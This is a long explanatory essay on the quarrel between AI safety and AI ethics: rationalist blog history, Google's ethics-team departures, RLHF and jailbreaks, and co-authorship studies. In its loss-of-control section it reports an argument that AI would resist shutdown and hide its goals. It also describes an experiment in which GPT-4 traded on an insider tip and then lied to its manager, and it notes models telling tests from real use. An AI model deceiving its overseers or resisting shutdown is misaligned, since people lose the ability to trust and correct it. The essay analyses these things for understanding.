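# How AI Safety Advocates Came to Describe AI Ethics as Politicized Content Policing

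## What AI safety, AI ethics and trust and safety each referred to

People in AI safety try to prevent AI from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. AI ethics covers research and advocacy on bias, discrimination, privacy, labour and accountability in AI systems already in use. Trust and safety is the online industry's name for the teams that set and enforce rules on harmful content and conduct.

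From about 2020, some writers close to AI safety began describing much of AI ethics, and the trust and safety work at AI companies, as left-wing politics and speech control. They also complained that this work had taken over the word "safety". In November 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson told students in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that the terms sound like synonyms. But he had learned that AI ethics and AI alignment (the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend) were "two communities that despise each other".

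### Auditing a hiring tool

A typical task in AI ethics is to test whether a hiring tool treats applicants differently by race or sex. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) includes among its early failures an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's".

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model received one profile at a time and had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. The race gap, in percentage points, is

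Δ = [P(yes | white name) − P(yes | Black name)] × 100.

Because the profiles match, only pairs in which the model picked one candidate and not the other affect this number. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, picked only the white-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant under a stricter test that accounts for the number of models. Gao and colleagues consider neither direction desirable. They describe a reversal between generations, but their evidence for the earlier generation is a single model from 2023. They suggest that the companies' later training caused the change, but they didn't test this.

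All three work in a finance department in Hong Kong, so the method is used well beyond ethics teams. Closer to the field, Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues audited pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for other firms, in 2020. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), the company's staff supplied information and helped with the code, the auditors judged on their own whether pymetrics kept its commitment to fairness, and their findings were favourable. Most people in AI ethics work in universities, and others work in company research groups or independent institutes. Their two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018.

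### Removing harassment from a platform

Trust and safety teams deal with people who cause harm while using a service as designed. Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, in *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, use this to distinguish the field from computer security. For example, a thief breaking into a database is a security problem, while an abusive message that the service stores and delivers correctly is a trust and safety problem. Alex Stamos was Facebook's chief security officer before teaching the subject at Stanford.

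In dogpiling, a crowd of accounts floods one person with abuse until that person recants or leaves. Beforehand, a content policy team has written the rule on harassment, and engineers have built the reporting button and the software that searches for abuse without waiting for a report. Reviewers compare each reported post with the rule. If the accounts look coordinated, an investigator can check whether they share a device. Lawyers handle any contact with the police. Platforms can respond to dogpiling with the same measures that Stamos (2026), in *Hate Speech, Incitement, and Harassment*, lists for hateful posts: blocking the post, putting a warning on it, suspending the user for a time or banning the account.

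Stamos also cites a September 2020 Pew survey of 10,093 American adults. Roughly four in ten had experienced online harassment, and half of those attributed it to politics. A team that enforces rules against harassment therefore spends part of its time handling political disputes, and either side may accuse it of favouring the other.

By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety, according to Citron and Waldman (2026) in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*. Companies have since fired many of them, and in Citron and Waldman's view the remaining work is turning into paperwork for legal compliance. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former professionals. They point out that most people in trust and safety are not content moderators.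 The field also covers marketplaces, dating apps and location trackers. Still, its members are open about setting limits on speech. Their professional association, TSPA, describes the work on its page *What We Do* as including policies that "define acceptable behavior and content online".

### Studying how an AI might escape control

The central worry in AI safety is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it more practically as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

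In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström explains why AI could take power from humans. He argues that people could build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take power, perhaps soon. Unless the builders take great care, such a machine may have goals that differ from human ones. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents changes to its goal. It would therefore have reason to resist being switched off and to hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. Häggström acknowledges that nobody has proved this with mathematical rigor.

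Researchers cannot safely stage the whole scenario, so they look for parts of it in existing models. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a London safety organisation. They had GPT-4 play a stock trader at an invented firm, put it under pressure to make money, and had a simulated colleague pass it an inside tip. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason, though nobody had instructed it to deceive. Häggström considers such cases isolated and fairly harmless in themselves, but he worries about a stronger model that deceives broadly and towards a hidden goal. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* still said that the systems of the day were not capable of causing loss of control, but warned that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which could hide dangerous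 abilities from testers.

AI safety research is done at non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, a few university centres, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has little contact with AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers from the two fields and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

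### Rationalists, effective altruists and accelerationists

Much of the early writing on AI safety came from the rationalists, a loose online community interested in how people reason and where reasoning goes wrong. The community's main forum is LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and many members also gathered around the blogs of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. By 2022, Yudkowsky had been warning for more than twenty years that AI could kill everyone.

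Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many came to rank extinction from AI among the most important problems, and a good number of safety researchers have a background in the movement.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most restrictions on it. Häggström counts the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among them. He regards AI safety and AI ethics as natural allies against accelerationists, though he notes that others have divided the camps differently.

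### How a company shapes what a model says

After its main training, a language model just continues whatever text it is given. Aaronson explained to his students that a model given racist invective may well produce more, since its training data contains plenty of similar text. Companies therefore train the model further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential form of the method in 2017 as a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI used a three-step version to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

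1. **Collect human comparisons.** People read several answers to the same request and rank them, following guidelines from the company.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A second network learns to give each answer *y* to a request *x* a score *r(x, y)* that predicts those rankings. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))). If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.
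3. **Train against it.** The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for straying too far from the original model keeps it from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

Politics can enter at the first step, when people rate answers. If the guidelines tell raters to mark down offensive answers, or if most raters share an outlook, the reward model learns those preferences. The formula treats a preference against bomb recipes the same way as a preference against jokes about women.

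Companies also have quicker tools. A system prompt is text that the company or developer places before the user's words, usually out of the user's sight. The one in the hiring audit began, "You are an HR hiring manager screening a job application." An output filter is a separate program that checks what the model has produced and can block it. OpenAI's content filters in 2022 aimed to stop hate speech, bad medical advice and advocacy of violence, among other things. A refusal is when a model declines a request, and the user often cannot tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter caused it.

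A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Häggström recalls that within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users had found ways to make it give instructions for cooking methamphetamine and produce racist slurs. The same safeguards were meant to block both, and "safety" was a natural name for all of them.

### "Woke" and "culture war"

"Woke" began in African American English as a word for being alert to racial injustice, and it spread widely with the Black Lives Matter protests of the 2010s. Critics then began using it to disparage progressive views on race, sex and similar subjects, or the habit of pressing those views on others. They use "woke AI" for AI systems that they believe companies have built to favour such views. A culture war is a political conflict over values and identity, such as abortion or religion in schools, rather than over taxes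 or wages. The sociologist James Davison Hunter popularised the phrase in the United States with a 1991 book.

### Three claims and a question of cause

The description of AI ethics as politicized content policing contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

AI ethics is political in a broad sense. The choice to audit hiring by race reflects a judgement about what matters, and Roytburg and Miller trace the field partly to critical theory and to the question of whose interests a system serves. Partisanship would require more, such as findings bent to suit one side or a refusal to look at harm done to the other, and the paired-résumé test has produced results in both directions. Aaronson told his audience that AI ethics people are "almost all on the political left", while alignment people are often centrists or libertarians, but he gave no figures and had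 said he was oversimplifying. Häggström presumes that ethicists hold all sorts of views but links many of them to identity politics and the social justice movement. Neither man measured ethicists' political views, and doing so would only partly settle whether the field is partisan.

The claim that AI ethics consists mainly of policing speech looks wrong as a description of published research. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 from AI safety. The words that set the ethics papers apart concern racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision. The paper's scheme for the field has six broad kinds of risk. One covers both discrimination and toxic language, and the others include leaks of private information and harms from automation.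 A single author sorted the papers from titles and abstracts, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The claim fits trust and safety much better. It may also fit what AI companies did with their products, but conference papers are not evidence of that either way.

The claim that AI ethics took the word "safety" from people working on catastrophe depends on who used the word, when, and for what. The online industry had trust and safety teams in the late 1990s, so at least one rival use of the word did not begin with AI ethics.

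Safety advocates mostly voiced their political complaint about AI ethics in blogs, posts and talks, so academic papers are a poor place to look for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 32 papers as outright attacks on the other field, and 26 of those came from the ethics side. They warn that their sample may miss what people write on social media and LessWrong. Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to step back, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethicists.

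Politicians and accelerationists later attacked "woke AI" in similar terms, and they may have got the argument from the safety writers. The similar wording is weak evidence of that, because conservatives had been making the same complaint about social media companies for years. Better evidence would be a politician or official citing these writers, or a phrase that can be traced from a blog to a policy document.

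## Rationalist writers and social-justice politics, 2007–2021

By 2020, the rationalists had been arguing about social justice for years. They used the term for activism against racism, sexism and similar forms of oppression, and often specifically for a style of activism that involved publicly criticising individuals and talking about "privilege" (advantages people have because of their sex or race, often without noticing). Many alignment writers therefore already knew these arguments when they encountered AI ethics.

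### A rule against partisan jabs

Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on 18 February 2007, before LessWrong existed. He argues that political disputes among early humans could decide who lived, who had allies and who found a mate, and that people today therefore treat arguments as soldiers. In his account, once people have picked a side, they support every argument for it, because admitting that one is weak feels like betraying their own side.

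Yudkowsky takes his example of a needlessly political illustration from AI. Researchers who study reasoning with conflicting rules use a standard puzzle: all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. Is Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky wonders why anyone would choose an example that distracts students and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He advises people who want to teach reasoning to avoid current politics and, if they need a political example, to use Louis XVI. He does not ask them to be apolitical, and he says in a footnote that he is neither a Republican nor a Democrat.

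The rule was hard to reconcile with the community's plans for AI. Anyone who wants a machine to act on humanity's values must decide whose values count and how to weigh them, and LessWrong users pointed out that this is a political question. Scott Aaronson, who was friendly with the rationalists, didn't share Yudkowsky's view that a general election is a meaningless popularity contest. He wrote in *Long-dreaded politics post* that he found it easy to choose the Democrats over the Republicans.

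In January 2014, a blogger called Apophemi argued in *Why I'm Not on the Rationalist Masterlist* that when people calmly debate ideas that could harm a group, members of that group learn that they aren't welcome. Some LessWrong users agreed. One worried that the forum attracted people who enjoy discussing sensitive subjects without emotion and put off the people those subjects affect. Another user replied that if nobody kept a place for dispassionate discussion, people would only discuss these subjects in anger.

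### Alexander on attacking the other side

Scott Alexander started his blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. In *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), he distinguished a straw man, an argument that nobody makes, from what he called a weak man, "a terrible argument that only a few unrepresentative people hold". He imagines an atheist who condemns religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals. The church exists, but it is an easy target, and the atheist suggests that other believers resemble it.

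That September, Alexander published *I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup*. He says that tolerance only counts towards people one dislikes, so a liberal with no objection to gay people deserves no credit for tolerating them. He then argues that people mostly hate groups that live nearby and differ from them in small ways. The Nazis, for example, hated German Jews, who resembled them in most respects, but allied themselves with the far more foreign Japanese.

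Alexander divides Americans into a conservative, religious Red Tribe and a liberal, secular Blue Tribe, with a small, libertarian-leaning Grey Tribe breaking away from the Blue. The tribes hardly mix. Polls found that nearly half of Americans were creationists, but he could not think of one among his friends. He concludes that the Blue Tribe's real outgroup is the Red Tribe, citing acquaintances who had disapproved of celebrating Osama bin Laden's death but happily celebrated Margaret Thatcher's.

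Alexander also cites an experiment by the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood, who asked people to choose between two students for a scholarship. When the résumés hinted at the students' parties, Democrats chose the Democrat about 80% of the time and Republicans chose the Republican 69% of the time. Race made much less difference. Near the end, Alexander applies the argument to himself. He belongs to the Grey Tribe, the Blue Tribe is his outgroup, and he had enjoyed writing the essay, so he could hardly claim to be tolerant.

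The scholarship experiment shows that people discriminate by party, but it doesn't show that this resembles racism. Someone who would be hurt by a party's policies may dislike its supporters for that reason, whereas racial prejudice needs no such reason. A critic of a later Alexander essay on racism made a related complaint in *Continued elsewhere* (2017). He thought Alexander was bright and well-intentioned, but read him as arguing that people are too quick to be outraged at racism.

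### Aaronson's comment and "Untitled"

In December 2014, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) removed the physicist Walter Lewin's popular lectures from its website after finding that he had sexually harassed a student online. In comment 171 on his own blog post about the case, Aaronson, then a professor at MIT, recalled that from adolescence into his twenties he had been terrified that showing any sexual interest in a woman would count as harassment. He wrote that feminist books, including Andrea Dworkin's, had deepened the fear, and that he had once begged a psychiatrist for drugs to remove his sex drive. He said he supported nearly all of feminism but did not recognise himself in the phrase "male privilege". He suggested that being a nerdy man might even have put him in one of society's least privileged classes.

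Critics found this last claim absurd because nerds, even if bullied at school, can become powerful in universities and technology companies, as Aaronson had. In a 2014 discussion on the website MetaFilter titled *Privilege doesn't mean you don't suffer*, some readers called his fears pathological.

The journalist Laurie Penny took Aaronson's suffering seriously in a reply that also ran in The New Republic. Penny had been a lonely, bullied teenager too, and objected to anyone, feminists included, using sexual shame as a weapon. But Penny blamed patriarchy, the social dominance of men, for the misery of shy, nerdy men, and argued that a sense of entitlement lets such men overlook racism and sexism. In *What I believe*, Aaronson called Penny's reply the most striking of the compassionate responses he had received from feminist women and recommended it to others who shared Penny's views.

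Alexander was less conciliatory in *Untitled*, which he posted on 1 January 2015. He argued that feminist writers had themselves mocked and shamed nerdy men, so Penny could not put all the blame on patriarchy. He also argued that sexist nerds don't explain the shortage of women in computing, since girls are already scarce in high-school computing classes. He later added a note calling it the "most controversial post I have ever written in ten years of blogging" and saying that he had been very angry when he wrote it but still stood by a lot of it.

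The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2015), doubted that feminists who abuse nerds were common. He had been a nerd for decades, 95% of his friends were male nerds, and he had almost never come across the problem outside Alexander's posts. He thought Alexander went out of his way to find hostile feminists. In effect, Caplan was accusing him of attacking a weak man. Alexander had joked in an earlier post that it was a ritual of his blog for him to criticise something in feminism and for commenters to answer that no feminist does it. He usually responded with links, which could prove that some feminists behaved this way, but neither man had evidence of how many did.

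### The parable of lightning

In *The Kolmogorov option* (2017), Aaronson wrote about Andrey Kolmogorov, a great Soviet mathematician who never publicly opposed the government. Aaronson suggested that Kolmogorov saw through the regime's lies but didn't pick fights he couldn't win. Kolmogorov built and protected a small bubble in which people could pursue truth. Alexander answered in *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017) that even a harmless false orthodoxy makes such bubbles hard to keep.

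He imagines that every government and university starts insisting that thunder comes before lightning. Nothing practical depends on it, so a sensible scientist might agree and get on with other work. But the authorities can't admit that the belief is a fiction and have to present it as a discovery. Curious people then notice that it conflicts with the speed of light, and the most honest of them speak up and lose their jobs. Teachers who encourage students to question things produce more dissenters, so schools replace them with teachers who don't. Careerists willing to repeat the false claim take the senior posts. If atheists or believers in global warming are more likely to dispute the claim, their enemies can use that to discredit them too.

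Silence like Kolmogorov's protects people who already know which subjects are dangerous. Alexander contrasts him with Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematician who wrote to Stalin's government that it was running the economy badly, apparently without realising the risk. Alexander therefore wants the cautious scientists to form a whisper network. They would privately warn newcomers which subjects to avoid, reassure people who doubt the orthodoxy, and correct those who go on to doubt everything else. He does not think this would solve the problem, but he prefers it to open defiance.

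The essay names no modern taboo, but writers applied its argument to Google's Gemini image generator in 2024. A reader, hnau, replied that the example was a poor one, because anyone can see that lightning comes before thunder and the false belief is useless to the society that teaches it. Real orthodoxies, hnau argued, often support an institution or settle a struggle for power, so someone who attacks one in the name of truth may damage something valuable or take a side without knowing it.

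In the parable, the unpopular view is also true by design, whereas in real disputes about sex or race people disagree about whether it is true. Alexander acknowledges that some heresies are completely wrong and suggests that a whisper network might be the only place to debate them well. But a secret network chooses its own members and hides its arguments from the people most likely to find the mistakes.

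### The end of the culture-war thread

Alexander's readers had a forum on Reddit, where arguments about Trump, gender and race began to crowd out other topics. The moderators confined these subjects to a single "culture war" thread, which grew to thousands of comments a week. Alexander was only an honorary moderator and rarely read the thread. In *RIP Culture War Thread* (February 2019), he explained why he had asked the moderators to close it.

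Opponents had described the thread, then the forum, and finally Alexander as neo-Nazi. He is Jewish, and he wrote that he votes almost entirely for Democrats. People posted his real name online and told his friends to drop him, and someone offered money for information to discredit him. One person called his clinic posing as a patient to try to get him fired. He had a nervous breakdown, though he kept working. He wrote that his own bad opinions and bad judgement had caused some of the hostility.

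Alexander's explanation of why websites close their comment sections applies well beyond his own forum. He argues that moderators can easily delete spam, slurs and abuse, but have a harder time with someone who politely defends a repellent view, such as tolerance of paedophilia, within the rules. Even if such posts make up 1% of a site, its enemies can ensure that the public hears about nothing else. If the owner bans them, the enemies move on to the next most offensive opinion. Companies use the term "brand safety" for protecting their reputation from association with offensive content. In Alexander's account, fear of that association is enough to make owners restrict speech, even if they don't share the critics' politics.

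His main evidence against the neo-Nazi label was a survey of his readers. Of those who took part in the thread, 51% placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre, and about 14% viewed Trump even somewhat favourably. He also reported that 7% identified as alt-right, a far-right movement associated with white nationalism, and one person as a neo-Nazi. When someone challenged him about the comments themselves, he checked ten at random and judged four neutral, three liberal and three conservative. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and he had an interest in the result.

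Some supporters of social justice valued the thread. One participant wrote that it had improved the political thinking of several dozen young people he knew on that side. Aaronson noted in *De-sneering my life* that the discussion continued on a new forum called TheMotte.

### The New York Times article

On 22 June 2020, Alexander replaced Slate Star Codex with a short farewell post, as Lewis-Kraus (2020) reported in The New Yorker. Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, was preparing an article about the blog and planned to print Alexander's surname, Siskind. Alexander objected that patients should not be able to read their psychiatrist's daily thoughts, and he feared for his safety. Tom Chivers, a journalist Metz had interviewed, wrote for UnHerd that Metz had told him the editors would not run the article without Alexander's real name. The Times said it aims to give readers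 accurate and relevant information about influential people.

Alexander left his job and returned to blogging in January 2021, under his full name, with Astral Codex Ten. The Times published its article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, on 13 February. It presented Slate Star Codex as a way to understand people in the technology industry, including leaders of AI companies, and argued that the blog's openness to every idea had let in dangerous ones. Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, read the article as arguing that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but considered the risk worth taking.

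Alexander's *Statement on New York Times Article* answered four of the article's criticisms. The Times had reported that he had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and then mentioned Murray's claims about race and IQ. The relevant passage of his post, which Alexander reproduced, is about poverty. He and Murray both doubted that a 55-year-old trucker could learn to code, and both favoured a guaranteed income. The Times therefore gave a misleading impression of the post. Days later, a former friend published an email that he said Alexander had sent him in 2014. It described "human biodiversity", a term for claims of genetic differences between races and other groups, as probably partly correct. If the email is genuine, the Times was closer to the truth about his opinions than about the post.

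The article also reported that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. He replied that he had meant a specific group whom he accused of bullying people until they became suicidal, and that he had crossed out the line years earlier. On women in technology, he repeated that girls lose interest before they reach the industry and that he had found no average difference in ability. He dismissed his supposed links to right-wing figures such as the investor Peter Thiel, with whom he had once exchanged about two sentences at a party. He had voted for Joe Biden in 2020.

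Alexander believed that the Times was punishing him for his protest. His evidence was a warning from unnamed people "in the know", and the Times could have covered an influential blog critically without wanting revenge.

### What readers believed

By their survey answers, neither LessWrong users nor Slate Star Codex readers were right-wing as a group. Of the 1,503 people who answered LessWrong's 2014 survey, about 39% chose "social democratic" as their politics, 28% liberal, 25% libertarian and 4.5% conservative. They included 221 registered Democrats and 55 registered Republicans. About 5,500 people responded when Alexander surveyed Slate Star Codex readers three years later. He reported in *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) that 59% were left of centre and 32% right of centre. On average, they rated Trump 1.7 out of 5 and gay marriage 4.5.

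Most readers were not hostile to feminism or social justice either. In partial results from LessWrong's previous survey, users rated feminism 3.82 out of 5 and the social justice movement 3.61, and women rated both higher than men did. In the 2014 survey, the averages were 3.67 and 3.15, both still above the midpoint of 3. That survey closed before Aaronson wrote comment 171, so the quarrel can't explain the lower figures. They may be lower because different people answered. In 2017, Slate Star Codex readers rated feminism 3.3, slightly lower than a small comparison group of online workers did.

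The people who wrote most had somewhat different politics from other users. LessWrong users who had published a full article on the main site rated feminism 3.47, compared with 3.84 for everyone else. On Slate Star Codex, readers who never commented averaged 4.5 on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), while those who commented many times a week averaged 6.3. That last group had only 45 people, but a few prolific commenters can make a mostly liberal site seem conservative to a visitor.

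The other side also had prolific writers. Ozy Brennan, who did much of the data analysis for the 2014 survey, defended feminism and transgender rights on the blog *Thing of Things*. The community is better described as mostly liberal, with some prominent critics of one style of left-wing politics, than as right-wing.

The survey respondents chose to take part, and few of them worked on AI. No question asked about AI ethics, but the 2014 survey asked users what they thought of the mission of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The published results list dozens of correlations between answers, down to about 0.1. They include none between support for that mission and views on feminism or social justice, so any connection was probably weak.

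## The departure of Google's AI ethics leaders and how alignment writers saw the field

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In June 2020, Gebru argued publicly with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, about a model that had turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. She left Google that December, and she and the company disagree about whether she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The events made news well beyond computer science.

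### A model that turned faces white

Researchers at Duke University released the model, PULSE, in 2020. It takes a tiny, pixelated photo of a face and produces a sharp one. PULSE invents the missing detail by searching through faces that another network can generate until it finds one that would match the pixelated photo if shrunk to the same size. Many faces pass this test, and the result is usually a person who doesn't exist.

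LeCun blamed the training data, writing on Twitter that the network had learned from photos of mostly white people and that the same system trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru replied that she was tired of this explanation and that the harms of machine learning aren't caused only by biased data. Researchers in her field had argued for years that harm also depends on who builds a system, what they use it for and who suffers from its mistakes. After a week of argument, LeCun asked people to stop attacking Gebru and each other and said he was leaving Twitter, though he later returned.

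Data matters, but an algorithm can magnify an imbalance in it. Suppose 80% of the faces that fit a pixelated photo are white. A program that picks one at random will return a white face 80% of the time, while a program that always picks the most typical face may return a white one every time. It is also not obvious what a fair result would be. A hiring program should ignore race, whereas a restored face should match the race of the person in the photo, which the program can only guess. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) describes later research on this problem.

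AI safety had no part in this exchange. LeCun dismisses the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, and he was defending how most AI developers thought about bias.

### Two exits from Google

Later that year, Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. They warned about the energy that training uses, datasets too big for anyone to inspect, and fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. They also expected models to repeat racist and sexist language from the web. But they criticised the crude remedy of discarding every web page that contained a word from a list of about 400 obscenities, pointing out that this could also remove pages written by and for LGBTQ people.

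In November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for doing so, and said that if Google refused them she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity. On 2 December, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest.

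Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to news reports, she had used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell remained a prominent critic of the company, and in 2024 she blamed the errors of its Gemini image generator on too little ethics work.

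Researchers on the ethics side generally accept Gebru's account. Silva writes in *Whose Safety?* (2026) that her paper led Google to fire her. The dispute was about a manager's right to block research and an employee's right to object, and neither side's account depended on rules for what a model may say.

### What alignment and rationalist writers said at the time

On 28 December 2020, less than four weeks after Gebru left Google, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a tweet that began, "Is somebody in 'AI ethics' Terribly Concerned about". The quotation marks and capital letters are sarcastic. Häggström calls it a snide remark and cites it as a rare case of someone in AI safety suggesting that ethicists should keep a lower profile. The opening mentions neither Google nor Gebru, and the date alone doesn't show that the tweet was about her case. Yudkowsky may have been complaining about priorities, finding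 it absurd that a field called AI ethics said so little about extinction. One sarcastic tweet is poor evidence that he saw the field as left-wing politics or censorship.

Scott Alexander made a fuller complaint in July 2021, after the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in The Washington Post that people should worry about the harm AI already does, for example to jobs, and not about superintelligence. Alexander replied that present harm is no evidence against future harm. The next day he considered a better version of the argument, that the public can only worry so much, so concern about one danger reduces concern about another. He pointed out that people rarely reason this way about other issues. For example, he said, nobody tells campaigners to stop worrying about police brutality and worry about fabricated evidence instead.

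*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists each camp's complaints about the other, citing Alexander's reply. The alignment side complains that ethicists dismiss uncontrollable AI without good arguments, use insults such as "fearmongering" and wrongly trace the whole movement to racism or eugenics. The ethics side complains that alignment people belittle its work and attract money and influence that could go towards existing harms. None of the alignment side's complaints concerns censorship or content rules. The list describes stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues were arguing against, but they had collected many examples of the quarrel, so a complaint about policing speech should have appeared if safety advocates had mainly seen ethicists that way.

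### Two political explanations

In his November 2022 lecture, after only five months of work on AI safety, Aaronson offered a political explanation for why the AI ethics and AI alignment communities "despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, two tiny rival groups in a Monty Python film that share a cause. In his summary, ethicists worry mainly that current AI is racist, and also that greedy companies will use it to get even richer, while the alignment community worries about extinction. He thought it natural that each side should feel the other was missing the point. He also thought their political differences surely added to the hostility, since the ethicists were left-wing and the alignment community was often centrist or libertarian.

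Aaronson criticised alignment too. He had stayed away from it for years because its researchers had no experiments or rigorous mathematics they could use to find out when they were wrong, which made "cult-like dynamics" a serious risk. He wanted a single field to cover every worry about AI, from racist output to extinction.

His summary also conflated two kinds of work by going straight from ethicists' worries about racist text to OpenAI's content filters. OpenAI chose those filters for its products, whereas AI ethics researchers study many systems that produce no text. A student who heard only this lecture could easily have concluded that AI ethics meant content filters.

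In his 2024 essay, Häggström tries to explain why many ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction. In his experience they rarely give arguments, and those they give are weak, so he looks for psychological causes. He calls this the most speculative part of the essay. He argues that the identity politics he associates with many ethicists, including Gebru, inclines people to see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and that a danger that would kill everybody equally doesn't fit that pattern. He suggests that they resolve the resulting discomfort by accepting even weak evidence against the danger.

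He also suggests that some ethicists have mocked Terminator scenarios so often that they have come to believe AI safety is silly. He puts some of the blame on safety advocates, himself included, for talking about people who might live millions of years from now, which makes the danger sound remote.

The political explanation does not easily account for LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen, who work outside AI ethics and also dismiss the danger, though neither is known for social-justice politics. Bristow and colleagues note that both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Häggström also starts from his own judgement that the ethicists' arguments are weak, and his main example is a debate in which he was one of the two speakers. Ethicists have a simpler reason to be hostile, since some lost their jobs at companies that now spend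 heavily on alignment.

### Who tells whom to step back

Häggström has better evidence for his finding that calls for the other side to step back come mostly from ethicists. He cites a 2023 Nature editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who called extinction from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". On the safety side, he found little beyond Yudkowsky's tweet and a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had called superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but had also said that people urgently needed to confront discrimination. Häggström writes that the safety people he talks to almost never complain about ethicists' work, only about ethicists wanting them to stop talking about extinction.

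Häggström says his heart is on the safety side, so people on that side may have their own reasons for being polite about ethics work, and he may have missed examples that ethicists would remember. Silva quotes one from 2023, when an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark answered that once everyone is extinct, all these other issues "cease to even matter". His answer gave the audience little reason to listen to ethicists, though he didn't ask ethicists to be quiet.

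### How separately the two fields publish

Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stayed within one field, which supports Aaronson's picture of two communities. But their other results make the gap look smaller, with the fields further apart than chance would put them, but not by a huge amount. A chain of five or fewer co-authorship steps connected a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

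Roytburg and Miller also warn that a few people connect the fields, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two. But the figure is still 86.4% when the field labels are shuffled. Prolific authors dominate almost any network of this kind, so the result shows little about ethics and safety specifically. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

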